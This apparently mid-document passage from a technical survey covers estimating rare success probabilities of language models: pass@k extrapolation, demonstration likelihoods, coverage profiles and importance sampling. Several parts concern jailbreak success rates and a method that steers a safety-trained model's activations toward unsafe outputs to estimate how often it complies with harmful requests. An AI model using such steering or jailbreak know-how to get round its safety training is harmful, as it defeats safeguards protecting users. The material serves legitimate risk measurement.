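Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception that supports this account. Under jailbreaking, its unsolved share fell faster than a power law. All of the harmful requests succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average decline.

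The theorems describe a continuous distribution that extends down to zero, but a real benchmark has a finite number of prompts. If all of them are solvable, the curve must eventually fall exponentially at the hardest prompt's rate, and if some are impossible, it must level off. A power law measured up to k = 10,000 is therefore evidence about how many prompts have a p above roughly one in 10,000, but it is little evidence about rarer successes. There is also little reason to expect a power law everywhere. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. A developer's own set of prompts, say 500 requests built from one template that ask for summaries of missing papers, might have nearly equal success probabilities and behave much more like a single prompt.

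### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples taken

A developer who can sample 10,000 responses across 500 prompts gets 20 responses per prompt, so the estimator only works up to k = 20. Results for larger k have to be predicted. Kazdan and colleagues mention that such predictions can be used in training to choose batches large enough that hard problems yield some successes.

The simplest approach is to fit a line to the measured part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extend it. The result depends heavily on which quantity is on the vertical axis. For the Beta(0.5, 4.5) prompts, we can extend a line through the exact values at k = 1 and k = 10 to k = 10,000, where 2.1% of prompts are truly unsolved. Fitting log pass@k gives a pass rate above 4,000%. Fitting the logarithm of the unsolved share gives 12% unsolved, and fitting the logarithm of −log pass@k, the form of the power law above, gives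 3.2%. The two starting values are exact, so none of these errors comes from noise.

Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting the pass@k curve by regression, because regression assumes independent points with equal variance, whereas all the points on a measured curve come from the same responses and vary by different amounts. For a single prompt with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others. They also warn that a power law holds only at large k, so a small sampling budget may cover only the part of the curve where another term dominates. In their tests, regression did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%. However, the regression formula they give makes log pass@k linear in log k, so its predictions can exceed 100%, unlike those of the form that Schaeffer and colleagues use. The choice of formula may therefore explain part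 of the poor result.

Another approach is to estimate how p varies across prompts and calculate the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues group the success rates into bins, the lowest of which holds the prompts with no successes, and fit a beta-like distribution to the number of prompts in each bin. On synthetic data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of regression, or matched regression's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples. Kazdan and colleagues later found that the binning puts too much weight on very hard prompts, so the method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

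Their replacement works with the raw counts. For each prompt i, let b_i be the number of responses and s_i the number of successes. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the probability of the observed count is

C(b_i, s_i) · B(s_i + α, b_i − s_i + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to one. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The developer multiplies these probabilities over all prompts, finds the α and β that make the product largest, and puts them into the formula for the unsolved share. Prompts with no successes need no special treatment.

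A fitted distribution also improves the estimate for an individual prompt with no observed successes. Suppose the fit gives Beta(0.5, 4.5) and a prompt has failed on all 100 tries. Its expected success probability is then 0.5/105, or about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one success in another 100 tries is 29%. Both figures depend on the assumption that the beta distribution describes the hardest prompts, about which counts of zero give the least information.

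The second part of the method decides where to spend the samples. At large k it hardly matters if an easy prompt has a p of 0.25 or 0.75, since the model will solve it either way. The procedure therefore gives each new sample to the prompt with the fewest successes so far. It breaks ties in favor of the prompt with the fewest attempts, and at random after that. Kazdan and colleagues support this with a calculation for an idealized case in which the values of p are already known. To minimize the variance of a simple estimate of pass@k, the number of samples for each prompt should be proportional to

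√(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1))

A prompt should receive the most samples when p = 1/(2k). For k = 100, a prompt with p = 0.005 should receive about 5,000 times as many samples as one with p = 0.1.

The beta-binomial fit stays valid under this rule because the choice of the next prompt depends only on results already in the data. However, the raw fraction s_i/b_i for a single prompt is biased upward because the procedure tends to leave a prompt just after a success. Stopping at the first success produces the same bias. A developer who needs both the extrapolated curve and reliable rates for particular prompts should draw a separate batch of fixed size for the rates.

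To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts on each of more than 100 programming problems, mathematics problems and jailbreaking prompts. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from small subsets of the attempts and compared the predictions with the full records. Their method predicted pass@k more accurately than the alternatives across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of theirs.

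The paper gives exact figures for a synthetic case with 64 prompts, 256 responses in total and k = 1,000. I took square roots of the reported errors to convert them to percentage points. The beta-binomial fit was off by about 0.4 points with equal allocation and 0.2 with adaptive allocation, while the older binned method was off by 17 and 5 points, respectively. The test favored the beta-binomial fit because the values of p were uniform between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution. The average pass@1,000 under that distribution is 99.9%.

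Estimation is harder when easy and impossible prompts are mixed. In another synthetic case, half the prompts had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. With few samples per prompt, the fit could not separate impossible prompts from hard ones and overestimated success. Adaptive allocation corrected this sooner because it moved most of the budget to prompts that had not yet produced a success. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the allocation from that of the fit.

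Even with unlimited samples, the method would find only the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true one. The records cannot resolve success probabilities below about one in 10,000, so the tests do not show how well the method predicts anything rarer. False positives from the judge also accumulate as k grows. All these methods predict results at larger k for a given set of prompts, but they do not predict the worst case among prompts the developer has not tested.

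### What pass@k leaves out

For one prompt, pass@k depends only on p. Two models that succeed on half their samples have the same pass@k at every k, even if one always gives the same solution and the other gives a hundred different ones. Many researchers still interpret a high pass@k at large k as a sign that a model has kept a variety of approaches.

Rath and colleagues tested this reading on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Using 1,500 grade-school problems, they trained some copies with GRPO and others with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples eight responses to each problem and trains the model to imitate the shortest correct one. Before and after training, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens), the entropy of the final answers, and the number of different final answers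 among 32 responses to each problem.

All three measures fell under GRPO and rose under rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in all three training runs of each method. On average, the number of different answers per problem fell by 1.3 under GRPO and rose by about 0.6 under fine-tuning. Pass@1 also differed, at 63.4% for GRPO and 57.1% for fine-tuning. At larger k the scores were close, with pass@8 at 91.4% for GRPO and 91.0% for fine-tuning, and pass@32 at 96.9% and 97.2%. The experiment could have missed real differences of two or three points at those values of k, so it does not show that the methods were equal there.

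Much of the change in the number of answers occurs because each of these problems has one correct answer, so a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to vary. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap in variety shrank to between 2% and 3%. The correct responses provide better evidence of reduced variety. Among these, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 15% lower under GRPO, and 14% lower after the researchers cut all responses to the same length. This comparison uses two runs per method because a software fault erased the responses from the third.

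Scores above 90% leave little room for differences, so Rath and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 harder competition problems, where pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO again beat fine-tuning at k = 1 and k = 2, but there was no detectable difference at k = 4 and above. They also tested the starting model on these problems, and it scored higher than every trained model at every k. Its lead over the fine-tuned models was statistically clear up to k = 4, while its lead over GRPO was within the noise. Without the starting model's scores, GRPO's lead over fine-tuning would have looked like a gain in ability on these problems.

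The experiment covers one small model and one training set, and Rath and colleagues cite conflicting results elsewhere on whether GRPO raises or lowers entropy. The argument from the definition does not depend on these results. For the missing paper, a p of 0.002 could come from one stock sentence or from many different denials, and pass@k would be the same. A developer who has drawn enough responses to find 16 successes can read them and count the different forms they take. If all 16 are the same sentence, reinforcement learning will probably reinforce that sentence.

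## Scoring expert demonstrations by their likelihood

When a behavior is too rare to appear in a developer's samples, counting successes gives only an upper limit on its probability, p(x). A developer who already has a good response from another source can compute the probability that the base model assigns to it. This takes one pass through the model and works even if that probability is one in a trillion. However, the result is not p(x), and it can be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller.

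### What to record

The first step is to obtain good responses that the base model did not write under the plain prompt. They can come from people, a stronger model, or the same model with extra help. *TREK* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the last two sources. Some of its solutions came from DeepSeek-V4, and others came from the model in training, with lessons from its earlier failures added to its prompt. The judge should check these responses like any others, because the probability of an unacceptable response does not count toward p(x).

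The developer then feeds the prompt and the demonstration to the base model and records the log-probability of each token in the demonstration given the text before it, even if the model assigns another token a higher probability. This is called teacher forcing. Log-probabilities use natural logarithms and are measured in nats, so a token with a probability of 74% has a log-probability of about −0.3. The developer also records each token's rank among all possible next tokens. The score includes the token that ends the response, because otherwise it would give the probability that a response begins with the demonstration, whether or not it continues.

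In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) applied this to competition mathematics. For each problem, Duan sampled a larger model from the same family 64 times, kept up to four correct solutions, and scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, using that model's chat template. The larger models produced a correct solution to 127 of the 156 problems that one base model rarely solved and 191 of the 249 that another rarely solved. The remaining problems have no score, so an average over the scored problems excludes those that even the larger model failed to solve.

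Duan computed several statistics from the token log-probabilities. The sequence log-probability is their sum, the log-probability of the whole response. The per-token mean divides this sum by the number of tokens, so that a developer can compare long and short responses. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the negative mean. The worst-step log-probability is the lowest log-probability of any token. It is meant to catch a single step that the model would hardly ever take, such as the key idea in a proof, which would have little effect on a mean over hundreds of tokens.

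The last statistic is the number of tokens ranked outside the model's top 16. Rank can distinguish between tokens that have the same log-probability. In the earlier example of the missing paper, the base model gave "No" a probability of 2% as the first word, behind "The" at 98%. "No" has a low log-probability, −3.9, but it is the model's second choice. An author's surname could have the same log-probability and rank twentieth because many surnames are possible at that point.

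Duan uses a trimmed mean, as do Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues explain that a long stretch of near-certain boilerplate can make a solution look closer to the model than it is, and one rare token can make it look further away, so they drop a fraction of the tokens from each end of the log-probability range. Duan keeps the central 90%. Trimming has a drawback, which two made-up demonstrations of 400 tokens illustrate. In the first, every token has a log-probability of −0.3. In the second, 390 tokens have −0.1 and ten have −8.1, or about one chance in 3,300 each.

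| Statistic | Even demonstration | Demonstration with ten hard tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | −120 | −120 |
| Per-token mean | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean of the central 90% | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Worst-step log-probability | −0.3 | −8.1 |
| Tokens outside the top 16 | 0 | up to 10 |

The sum and the plain mean don't distinguish between the two demonstrations. The trimmed mean favors the second because it drops all ten hard tokens. That is the right result if those tokens are odd spellings, but if they are the steps that make the solution work, the trimmed mean leaves out the tokens that explain why the model fails.

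### Why one demonstration gives only a lower bound

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) treats a reference solution as one of the correct responses, which have total probability p(x). The reference solution's probability is therefore only a lower bound on p(x).

For the even demonstration in the table, the bound is e^(−120), or about 8 × 10^(−53). Yet the same model may succeed in 5% of its samples using other wordings. It would take about 10^51 responses roughly as unlikely as this one to add up to 5%. Two equally good choices at each of 169 of the 400 tokens would produce that many.

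At a temperature of zero, the model would write this demonstration every time, because each token has a probability of 74% and is therefore the most likely token at its position. At a temperature of 1, practically every sample differs from the demonstration somewhere, and many of the differences may be harmless.

A raw log-probability of −120 therefore doesn't show that a demonstration is difficult for the model, because the model's own samples of that length may well score about the same. As a diagnostic, Xu and colleagues subtract the average score of the model's own responses to the prompt from the demonstration's score. A difference near zero means that the demonstration looks, token for token, much like what the model usually writes. The difference still doesn't give p(x), because the model's usual responses may be wrong, and a wrong solution can differ from a right one in only a few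 tokens.

The bound is useful when acceptable responses are short and few. If the prompt calls for a single word and the demonstration has a log-probability of −4, p(x) is at least 1.8%.

For longer responses, the developer can tighten the bound by feeding in only the beginning of a demonstration and sampling the rest. If the model assigns the opening probability a and then succeeds with probability q, p(x) is at least a × q. In the missing-paper example, the opening "No" gives a bound of 2% × 10%, or 0.002, which equals p(x) because all the denials start with "No". A few hundred samples after "No" would be enough to estimate the 10%, whereas measuring 0.002 directly takes thousands. If other openings also led to denials, the bound would not count them.

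### Style, length and several demonstrations

Likelihood depends on style as well as substance, and the effect of style is large. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and scored the originals and the rewrites with GPT-2, a small older model that took no part in the rewriting. The average perplexity was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The fall from 22.8 to 17.7 is about a quarter of a nat per token, but over 400 tokens it would multiply the probability of the text by about 10^44. Even the smallest change, from 22.8 to 21.8, would multiply it by tens of millions.

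An older experiment, in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), found the same pattern in answers to questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat assigned much lower perplexity to answers written by language models than to human answers to the same questions. Chat training might explain the result for those two models, but GPT-2 had no such training. If people wrote the demonstrations for some prompts and a model wrote them for others, differences in score between prompts would partly reflect who wrote the demonstrations.

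To measure the mismatch, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) prompts the model with its own answer to a different question and an instruction to follow that answer's style, then computes the perplexity of the candidate response. A fluent response whose reasoning differs from the model's usual reasoning then scores worse than it would under plain perplexity. The example answers a different question so that the model cannot copy it, and whether the example is correct matters little.

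That method makes the score more sensitive to style, which suits its purpose of choosing training data that is familiar to the model. A developer who wants to discount style could instead add to the prompt an unrelated example written in the demonstration's style. If this raises the score from −120 to −80, at least 40 nats of the original improbability came from things that one example can fix. But the new score is for a different prompt, so it does not bound the original p(x).

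Length distorts the sum and the mean in opposite ways. Every token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so a thorough demonstration looks less likely than a terse one. Padding, however, can raise the mean. For example, adding 400 tokens of boilerplate at −0.02 each to the even demonstration lowers its sum from −120 to −128 but raises its mean from −0.3 to −0.16. The developer has to multiply the mean by the length again before using it to bound p(x).

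If a developer has several different demonstrations for one prompt, the sum of their probabilities is still a lower bound on the probability of the desired behavior, but adding them rarely raises the bound much. Four demonstrations with log-probabilities of −120 raise it from e^(−120) to about e^(−118.6). If one has a log-probability of −30 and the rest −120, the first contributes nearly all of the sum. Averaging the log-probabilities instead measures how likely a typical demonstration is, rather than the total probability of the behavior.

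To find the closest demonstrations, Xu and colleagues rank verified solutions by trimmed mean on prompts that the model in training rarely solves. They fine-tune the model briefly on the top few and then return to GRPO. With solutions from DeepSeek-V4, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME from 36.9% with GRPO alone to 40.3%. The whole procedure produced this gain, and the new solutions could have contributed more than the ranking. Duan takes each problem's statistics from the solution whose worst step is best, and found that averaging over all the solutions changed the results for one base model only slightly. But taking the best of several solutions favors prompts with more demonstrations, since the best of four tends to beat a single one. The stronger model probably also finds those prompts easier, so the developer should use the same number of demonstrations for each prompt.

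### Scoring only the final answer

When a problem has one short correct answer, the developer can let the base model do its own reasoning and score only the answer. *RAVR* (2025) works with the two probabilities involved, that of the reference answer after a particular chain of reasoning and that of the reference answer overall. The second is the average of the first over the chains that the model would sample:

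P(answer | x) = average over sampled reasoning z of P(answer | x, z)

The developer samples a chain of reasoning from the model, stops it before the answer, measures the probability of the correct answer at that point, and averages over many chains. This mostly avoids the problem that an expert's wording may be unlikely under the model, because the model writes the reasoning itself. The average also estimates the model's overall probability of answering correctly, while the likelihood of a full demonstration gives only a lower bound on it.

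The estimate is at least as precise as counting correct answers in the same number of samples. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proves this for the gradients used in training. Replacing a sampled answer with its probability removes one source of randomness and adds none, and the same argument applies to estimating the probability itself. The gain in precision depends on how much of the uncertainty is in the chain and how much is in the answer that follows it. Suppose the overall probability is 0.002. If the model is guessing, so that the correct answer has a probability of 0.002 after every chain, one chain is enough. If one chain in 500 leads to the right answer with certainty and the others never do, the developer needs as many samples as counting requires. Worked mathematics is often closer to the second case, because the answer is nearly settled by the end of a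 derivation.

Like an answer checker, this score gives full credit to lucky answers from bad reasoning. It also ignores equivalent forms of the answer, so if the reference is "1/2", the probability of "0.5" doesn't count. It doesn't work for the missing paper case, where the desired behavior has no single short answer.

### The coverage profile

For behaviors of that kind, the developer needs to know how improbable a good response has to be. Suppose a policy samples from the base model and discards every failure. If the base model succeeds 5% of the time, this policy makes each successful response 20 times as likely as the base model does. The even demonstration's log-probability is then −117, only slightly higher than the base model's −120. Both probabilities are tiny because there are so many possible wordings, but their ratio is 20, which is 1/p(x).

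The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues uses this ratio in place of the raw likelihood:

Cov_N = the probability that π_good(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from the good policy. Cov_N is the share of the good policy's responses that the base model is at least N times less likely to produce, so lower is better. N corresponds roughly to a number of attempts. If the good policy is the base model with its failures discarded, Cov_N is the share of prompts on which the base model succeeds with probability 1/N or less. For the earlier set of prompts, whose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, Cov_100 would be 23% and Cov_1000 would be 7%.

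For any other good policy, differences in wording also affect Cov_N. For example, Cov_N would be close to 1 even at a large N for the earlier policy that always reports a missing paper with the same sentence.

Chen and colleagues prove two results that relate the profile to best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If Cov_N is at most one half, 2N·log(1/ε) draws are enough to come within Cov_N + ε of the good policy's average reward. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 921 draws. The second result is that for any base model and any good policy, there is some reward under which N draws fall short of the good policy's average by at least half of Cov_2N. This is a worst case, because the reward in the proof accepts only responses that the base model makes much less likely than the good policy does. The shortfall can be much smaller with a judge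 that accepts many wordings. Neither result is about reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for it to succeed remain unclear.

The demonstrations don't have to come from the good policy. Suppose only a tenth of the responses in a collection are good, and a fraction ε of the collection consists of responses that are at least N/10 times as likely there as under the base model. Then sampling on the order of N responses from the base model succeeds with probability at least about 1 − 10ε.

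### Why a mean can mislead

The usual measure of fit is the KL divergence of the base model from the good policy, which is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio. Training on demonstrations lowers it. Chen and colleagues describe the coverage profile as a refinement of this mean, since it records how often the log-ratio exceeds any given level. The two are related by a bound that holds for N above e:

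Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

The proof uses the quantity log r − 1 + 1/r, where r is the ratio. This quantity is never negative, and it rises with r once r exceeds 1. Its average under the good policy is at most KL, because the average of 1/r is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches log N − 1 + 1/N is therefore at most KL divided by that level. Dropping the 1/N gives the bound.

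A small KL therefore guarantees good coverage, but models with equal KL can have very different coverage. Suppose model A has a log-ratio of 2 on every good response, while model B has a log-ratio of 0 on 95% of them and 40 on the other 5%, so both have a KL of 2. Model A makes every good response e^2, or about 7.4, times less likely than the good policy does. At N = 5, Cov_N is therefore 100% for A and 5% for B, so B is better. At N = 100, it is 0% for A and still 5% for B, so A is better, although the bound is 55% for both.

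Such ratios would arise if A succeeded on every prompt with a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%, while B always succeeded on 95% of prompts and practically never on the rest. A would solve 52% of prompts with five tries each and nearly all of them with 100, while B would solve 95% either way. For training, A is the better starting point even with small groups. About 69% of its groups of eight tries would contain a success, and nearly all of those would also contain failures to compare it with. Every group from B would be all successes or all failures, so GRPO would learn nothing from them.

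The mean can even be infinite while coverage is nearly perfect. If a model assigns zero probability to a behavior that makes up 0.1% of good responses, the KL is infinite, but Cov_N is 0.1% at every large N.

### Graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested this on small transformers that learn to find paths through graphs, a task in which the good policy's probabilities are known exactly. In the first experiment, each graph had four valid paths from a start to a target, with eight layers in between. On 90% of the graphs, the good policy took even-numbered nodes in even layers and odd-numbered nodes in odd layers wherever it had a choice, and on the other 10% it did the reverse. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but extracting it was too hard for the model.

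During fine-tuning, the KL fell steadily, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. Among the saved checkpoints, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL did when N was large, and about equally well when N was small.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model splits its probability between the two rules in the same way on every graph. With an even split, both kinds of good path are half as likely as they should be, so the KL is 0.69 and Cov_5 is zero. A 90 to 10 split lowers the KL to 0.33, the minimum for a model that cannot tell the classes apart. But the good path on the rarer graphs is then a tenth as likely as it should be, and Cov_5 rises to 10%. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 82%, while pass@5 falls from 97% to 94%.

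The second experiment varied the number of layers from 8 to 16 to 24. The KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of layers, and the coverage profile did not change with it. The design explains why. On 94% of the graphs there was only one valid path, which the model learned quickly. On 5%, half the layers offered a choice that followed a rule too difficult to learn. A model that found valid paths there but guessed among them would make the good path 16 times too unlikely with 8 layers and 4,096 times with 24. The KL counts the size of the miss, but Cov_10 counts only that the model missed on 5% of the graphs. (On the last 1%, the good policy itself chose at random.)

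This matters for language models because the KL of a whole response tends to grow with its length. The number of attempts needed to guarantee a given success rate under the bound would then grow exponentially with length. That is far too pessimistic if most of the KL comes from a few cases where the model has almost no chance of success.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of why training on next-token prediction gives good coverage despite a large KL. Each training response that a model makes N times too unlikely adds about log N to the training loss, so the best-fitting model cannot do this to many responses. Their bound on Cov_N shrinks as the data grows and does not explicitly depend on response length. It assumes that the model class contains the true data distribution and that training finds the best-fitting model in that class.

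For a simplified linear model, however, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which coverage gets worse with length after one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent through the data. They prove that normalizing the size of each gradient step removes this dependence on length.

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, found a similar conflict when they changed the fine-tuning method. Their method compares each demonstration's current likelihood with its likelihood at the start, and skips the demonstrations whose likelihood has risen the most. On a graph task, ordinary fine-tuning reached the best average loss and pass@1, but three versions of their method reached a much higher pass@8. When they fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on code, their method raised pass@16 on one programming benchmark from 74.7% to 78.8% and lowered pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4%. In both cases, a developer who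 looked only at loss or pass@1 would have preferred the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Choosing a checkpoint without knowing the good policy

Malladi and colleagues measured pass@k because the good policy's probabilities are usually unknown, and so is the coverage profile that depends on them. The developer can measure the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is an upper bound on the KL, but this bound is useless here. With demonstrations like the even one, the average is 120 nats, so the resulting bound on Cov_N stays above 100% until N exceeds e^121.

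If the demonstrations come from a teacher model whose probabilities the developer can read, the developer can compute the ratio of the teacher's probability to the base model's. When the teacher keeps only correct solutions, the filtered probability of a correct solution is its original probability divided by the teacher's pass rate on the prompt. Suppose the teacher gives a correct solution a log-probability of −90 and passes half the time. The filtered log-probability is then −89.3, and if the base model gives the same solution −120, the ratio is about 2 × 10^13. The base model might still succeed in 5% of its samples with differently worded solutions, so these ratios measure how well it covers that teacher's solutions and can badly understate its ability. The developer can also use the ratios to reweight the teacher's samples into an estimate of p(x).

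The developer can choose among checkpoints without using the good policy's probabilities. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares every pair of checkpoints. For each rival, the developer calculates the share of demonstrations that the rival makes at least N times as likely as the checkpoint being scored does. The checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest score.

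For example, models A and B have the same average log-likelihood on the demonstrations, so the usual criterion cannot choose between them. B assigns 95% of the demonstrations 7.4 times the probability that A does, and A assigns the other 5% e^38 times the probability that B does. At N = 5, A scores 95% and B scores 5%, so B wins with the lower score. At N = 100, A scores 0% and B still scores 5%, so A wins. Both results agree with the true coverage profile, which the tournament does not use.

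In the first graph experiment, the tournament selected checkpoints with a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. The theoretical guarantee is looser. With N = 100, one version bounds the winner's Cov_1000 by a constant times the sum of the best candidate's Cov_10, 0.1, and a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. A second version of the tournament removes the 0.1 by also using samples from the candidates, but its guarantee requires one candidate to be close to the good policy on every response. A tournament only ranks the candidates, so it will pick a winner even if all of them cover the good responses badly.

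When a checker is available, pass@k at a large k is a more direct criterion. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) used it on robot policies, which lost coverage late in pretraining. After several kinds of further training, an earlier checkpoint with similar pass@1 but higher pass@k at large k outperformed the final one. This pattern did not extend to much earlier checkpoints with lower pass@1. On some tasks, one of these eventually overtook the selected checkpoint, but only with a large enough reinforcement learning budget.

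## Estimating success probabilities too small to observe on a prompt

Measuring pass@k requires some successes, but on some prompts hundreds of samples contain none. Suppose a user asks about the missing paper so confidently that the base model's success probability falls from 0.002 to 0.0005. A batch of 500 responses then has a 78% chance of containing no honest answer. If it contains none, the upper limit, 3/n, is 0.6%, twelve times the true value. Getting 16 successes would take 32,000 responses on average. Rare-event estimation needs far fewer because it makes successes more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change.

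### Importance sampling over responses

Importance sampling draws responses from a helper distribution that succeeds more often than the base model. The helper can be the base model with a hint in its prompt ("check first whether this paper exists"), a copy fine-tuned on honest answers, or a stronger model. The developer weights each successful response by its probability under the base model, given the original prompt without the hint, divided by its probability under the helper. Failures get a weight of zero, and the estimate of p(x) is the average weight over all draws.

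If the helper makes a response 5,000 times as likely as the base model does, that response turns up 5,000 times as often, and each appearance counts for 1/5,000. The two effects cancel on average. How well they cancel in a single run depends on which successes the helper favors. Suppose there are two types of honest answer, and that all wordings of a type have the same weight:

| Type of success | Base model | Helper | Weight |
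|---|---|---|---|
| A: a flat denial | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| B: a denial that suggests real papers | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0005, which is correct. But a run of 100 draws has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no B. The estimate then comes only from the roughly 50 flat denials and is about 0.0001, a fifth of the true value. Another 37% of runs contain one B and give an estimate of about 0.0005. The remaining 26% contain two or more and give about 0.0009 or more.

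A run that misses B also looks precise. Its successes all have the same small weight, so the standard error calculated from the run is about 0.00001, and the true value is 40 standard errors from the estimate. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, also fails to reveal the problem. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it approximates how many equally weighted successes would be as informative. It is 1.6 for a run with 50 A's and one B, which clearly shows that one response determines the result, but it is 50 for a run with 50 A's and no B, which gives no sign that B is missing.

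Most runs therefore underestimate the probability, and the average is right only because occasional large overestimates balance the many small underestimates. This skew grows as the helper gives less probability to a common kind of success. If the helper gave B a probability of 0.001, 90% of runs would produce an estimate of about 0.0001, and a run with a single B would produce an estimate of 0.0041.

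*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any helper that gives every possible success a positive probability, but its variance can be lower or higher than that of plain sampling. With the flawed helper in the table, 100 draws have the same variance as about 3,200 plain samples. If that helper gave B a probability of only 0.0001, the variance would be three times that of plain sampling. The best helper draws only successes, in proportion to their base probabilities, which here means 20% A and 80% B. Every weight is then 0.0005, so a single draw gives the exact answer. This ideal helper is the base model with its failures discarded, and sampling from it takes a lot of compute when successes are rare.

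### Choosing a helper

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage when a helper gives a response too little probability relative to the base model. The paper's helpers are copies of the base model with parameters slightly changed by gradient-based optimization.

A helper's coverage depends on how it is trained. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) compared several training methods on a task where the model writes 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token continuation. They measured each helper's KL divergence from the ideal distribution, averaged over the ideal distribution's responses, so responses the helper neglects count heavily. A helper trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had a divergence of 14.1 nats, compared with 4.9 for one trained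 to imitate exact samples from the ideal distribution. Reinforcement learning can settle on a few responses that score well, so a helper can look successful while missing much of p(x).

Long responses also cause a problem, because the logarithm of a weight is a sum over tokens and small differences between the models accumulate. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 6 nats, and a handful of responses will hold most of the total weight in any sample of practical size.

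Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address this by switching from the helper to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. Every later token then has a ratio of 1. In the example, switching after 20 tokens reduces the standard deviation from 6 to 1.3 nats. They also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original model's share of the mixture is α, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α, although the product over a long response still can. Drawing a tenth of the complete responses from the base model, and using the combined distribution in the denominator, would cap every weight at ten.

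Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a safety-trained model complies with a harmful request. Their helper was the same model with a vector added to its internal activations. This vector was the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They chose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used one helper for all of them. For the missing paper, a developer could build the vector from honest answers and invented summaries.

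Top-p sampling from the helper makes the weights wrong because it removes some successes completely, as it does with the base model. The weights are also wrong if the helper is a stronger model with a different tokenizer, because it divides the same text into different tokens and its token probabilities don't correspond to the base model's. A commercial model whose probabilities aren't available can't serve as the helper, but its responses can still serve as demonstrations.

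### Splitting a rare success into stages

Splitting needs only the base model. It divides the path to success into stages, each of which the model passes fairly often. The developer runs many attempts up to the first stage and saves the ones that pass. New attempts then continue from randomly chosen saved ones to the second stage, and so on. The product of the pass rates estimates the probability of passing every stage. The previous section's calculation for responses that begin with "No" was a simple case, in which the model's probabilities gave the first factor exactly.

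Suppose a task has three stages with pass rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so that p(x) is 0.00025. With n runs at each stage, the squared relative error of the product is

∏ (1 + (1 − p_i)/(n·p_i)) − 1

which is 1.045 × 1.095 × 1.095 − 1, or 0.25, for n = 200. The relative error is therefore about 50%. That is rough, but 600 plain runs would yield 0.15 successes on average and most likely none. Plain sampling would need about 16,000 runs for the same precision.

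The formula assumes all attempts saved at a stage are equally promising. The third stage starts from only about ten survivors. If two of them are much better than the rest, the result depends on how many good ones happened to survive, and the error is larger than 50%. The product also leaves out any success that skips a stage or takes the stages in another order.

### Milestones and expert help

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues applied this idea to agents, language models that use tools to work through a task. Their milestone method starts the agent at each milestone from a state taken from a human-written solution, then multiplies the success rates. When the agent could not pass a milestone, they used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N continuations, sorted by their probability under the model, and an expert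 selects the first one that seems to make progress. Selecting the continuation in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

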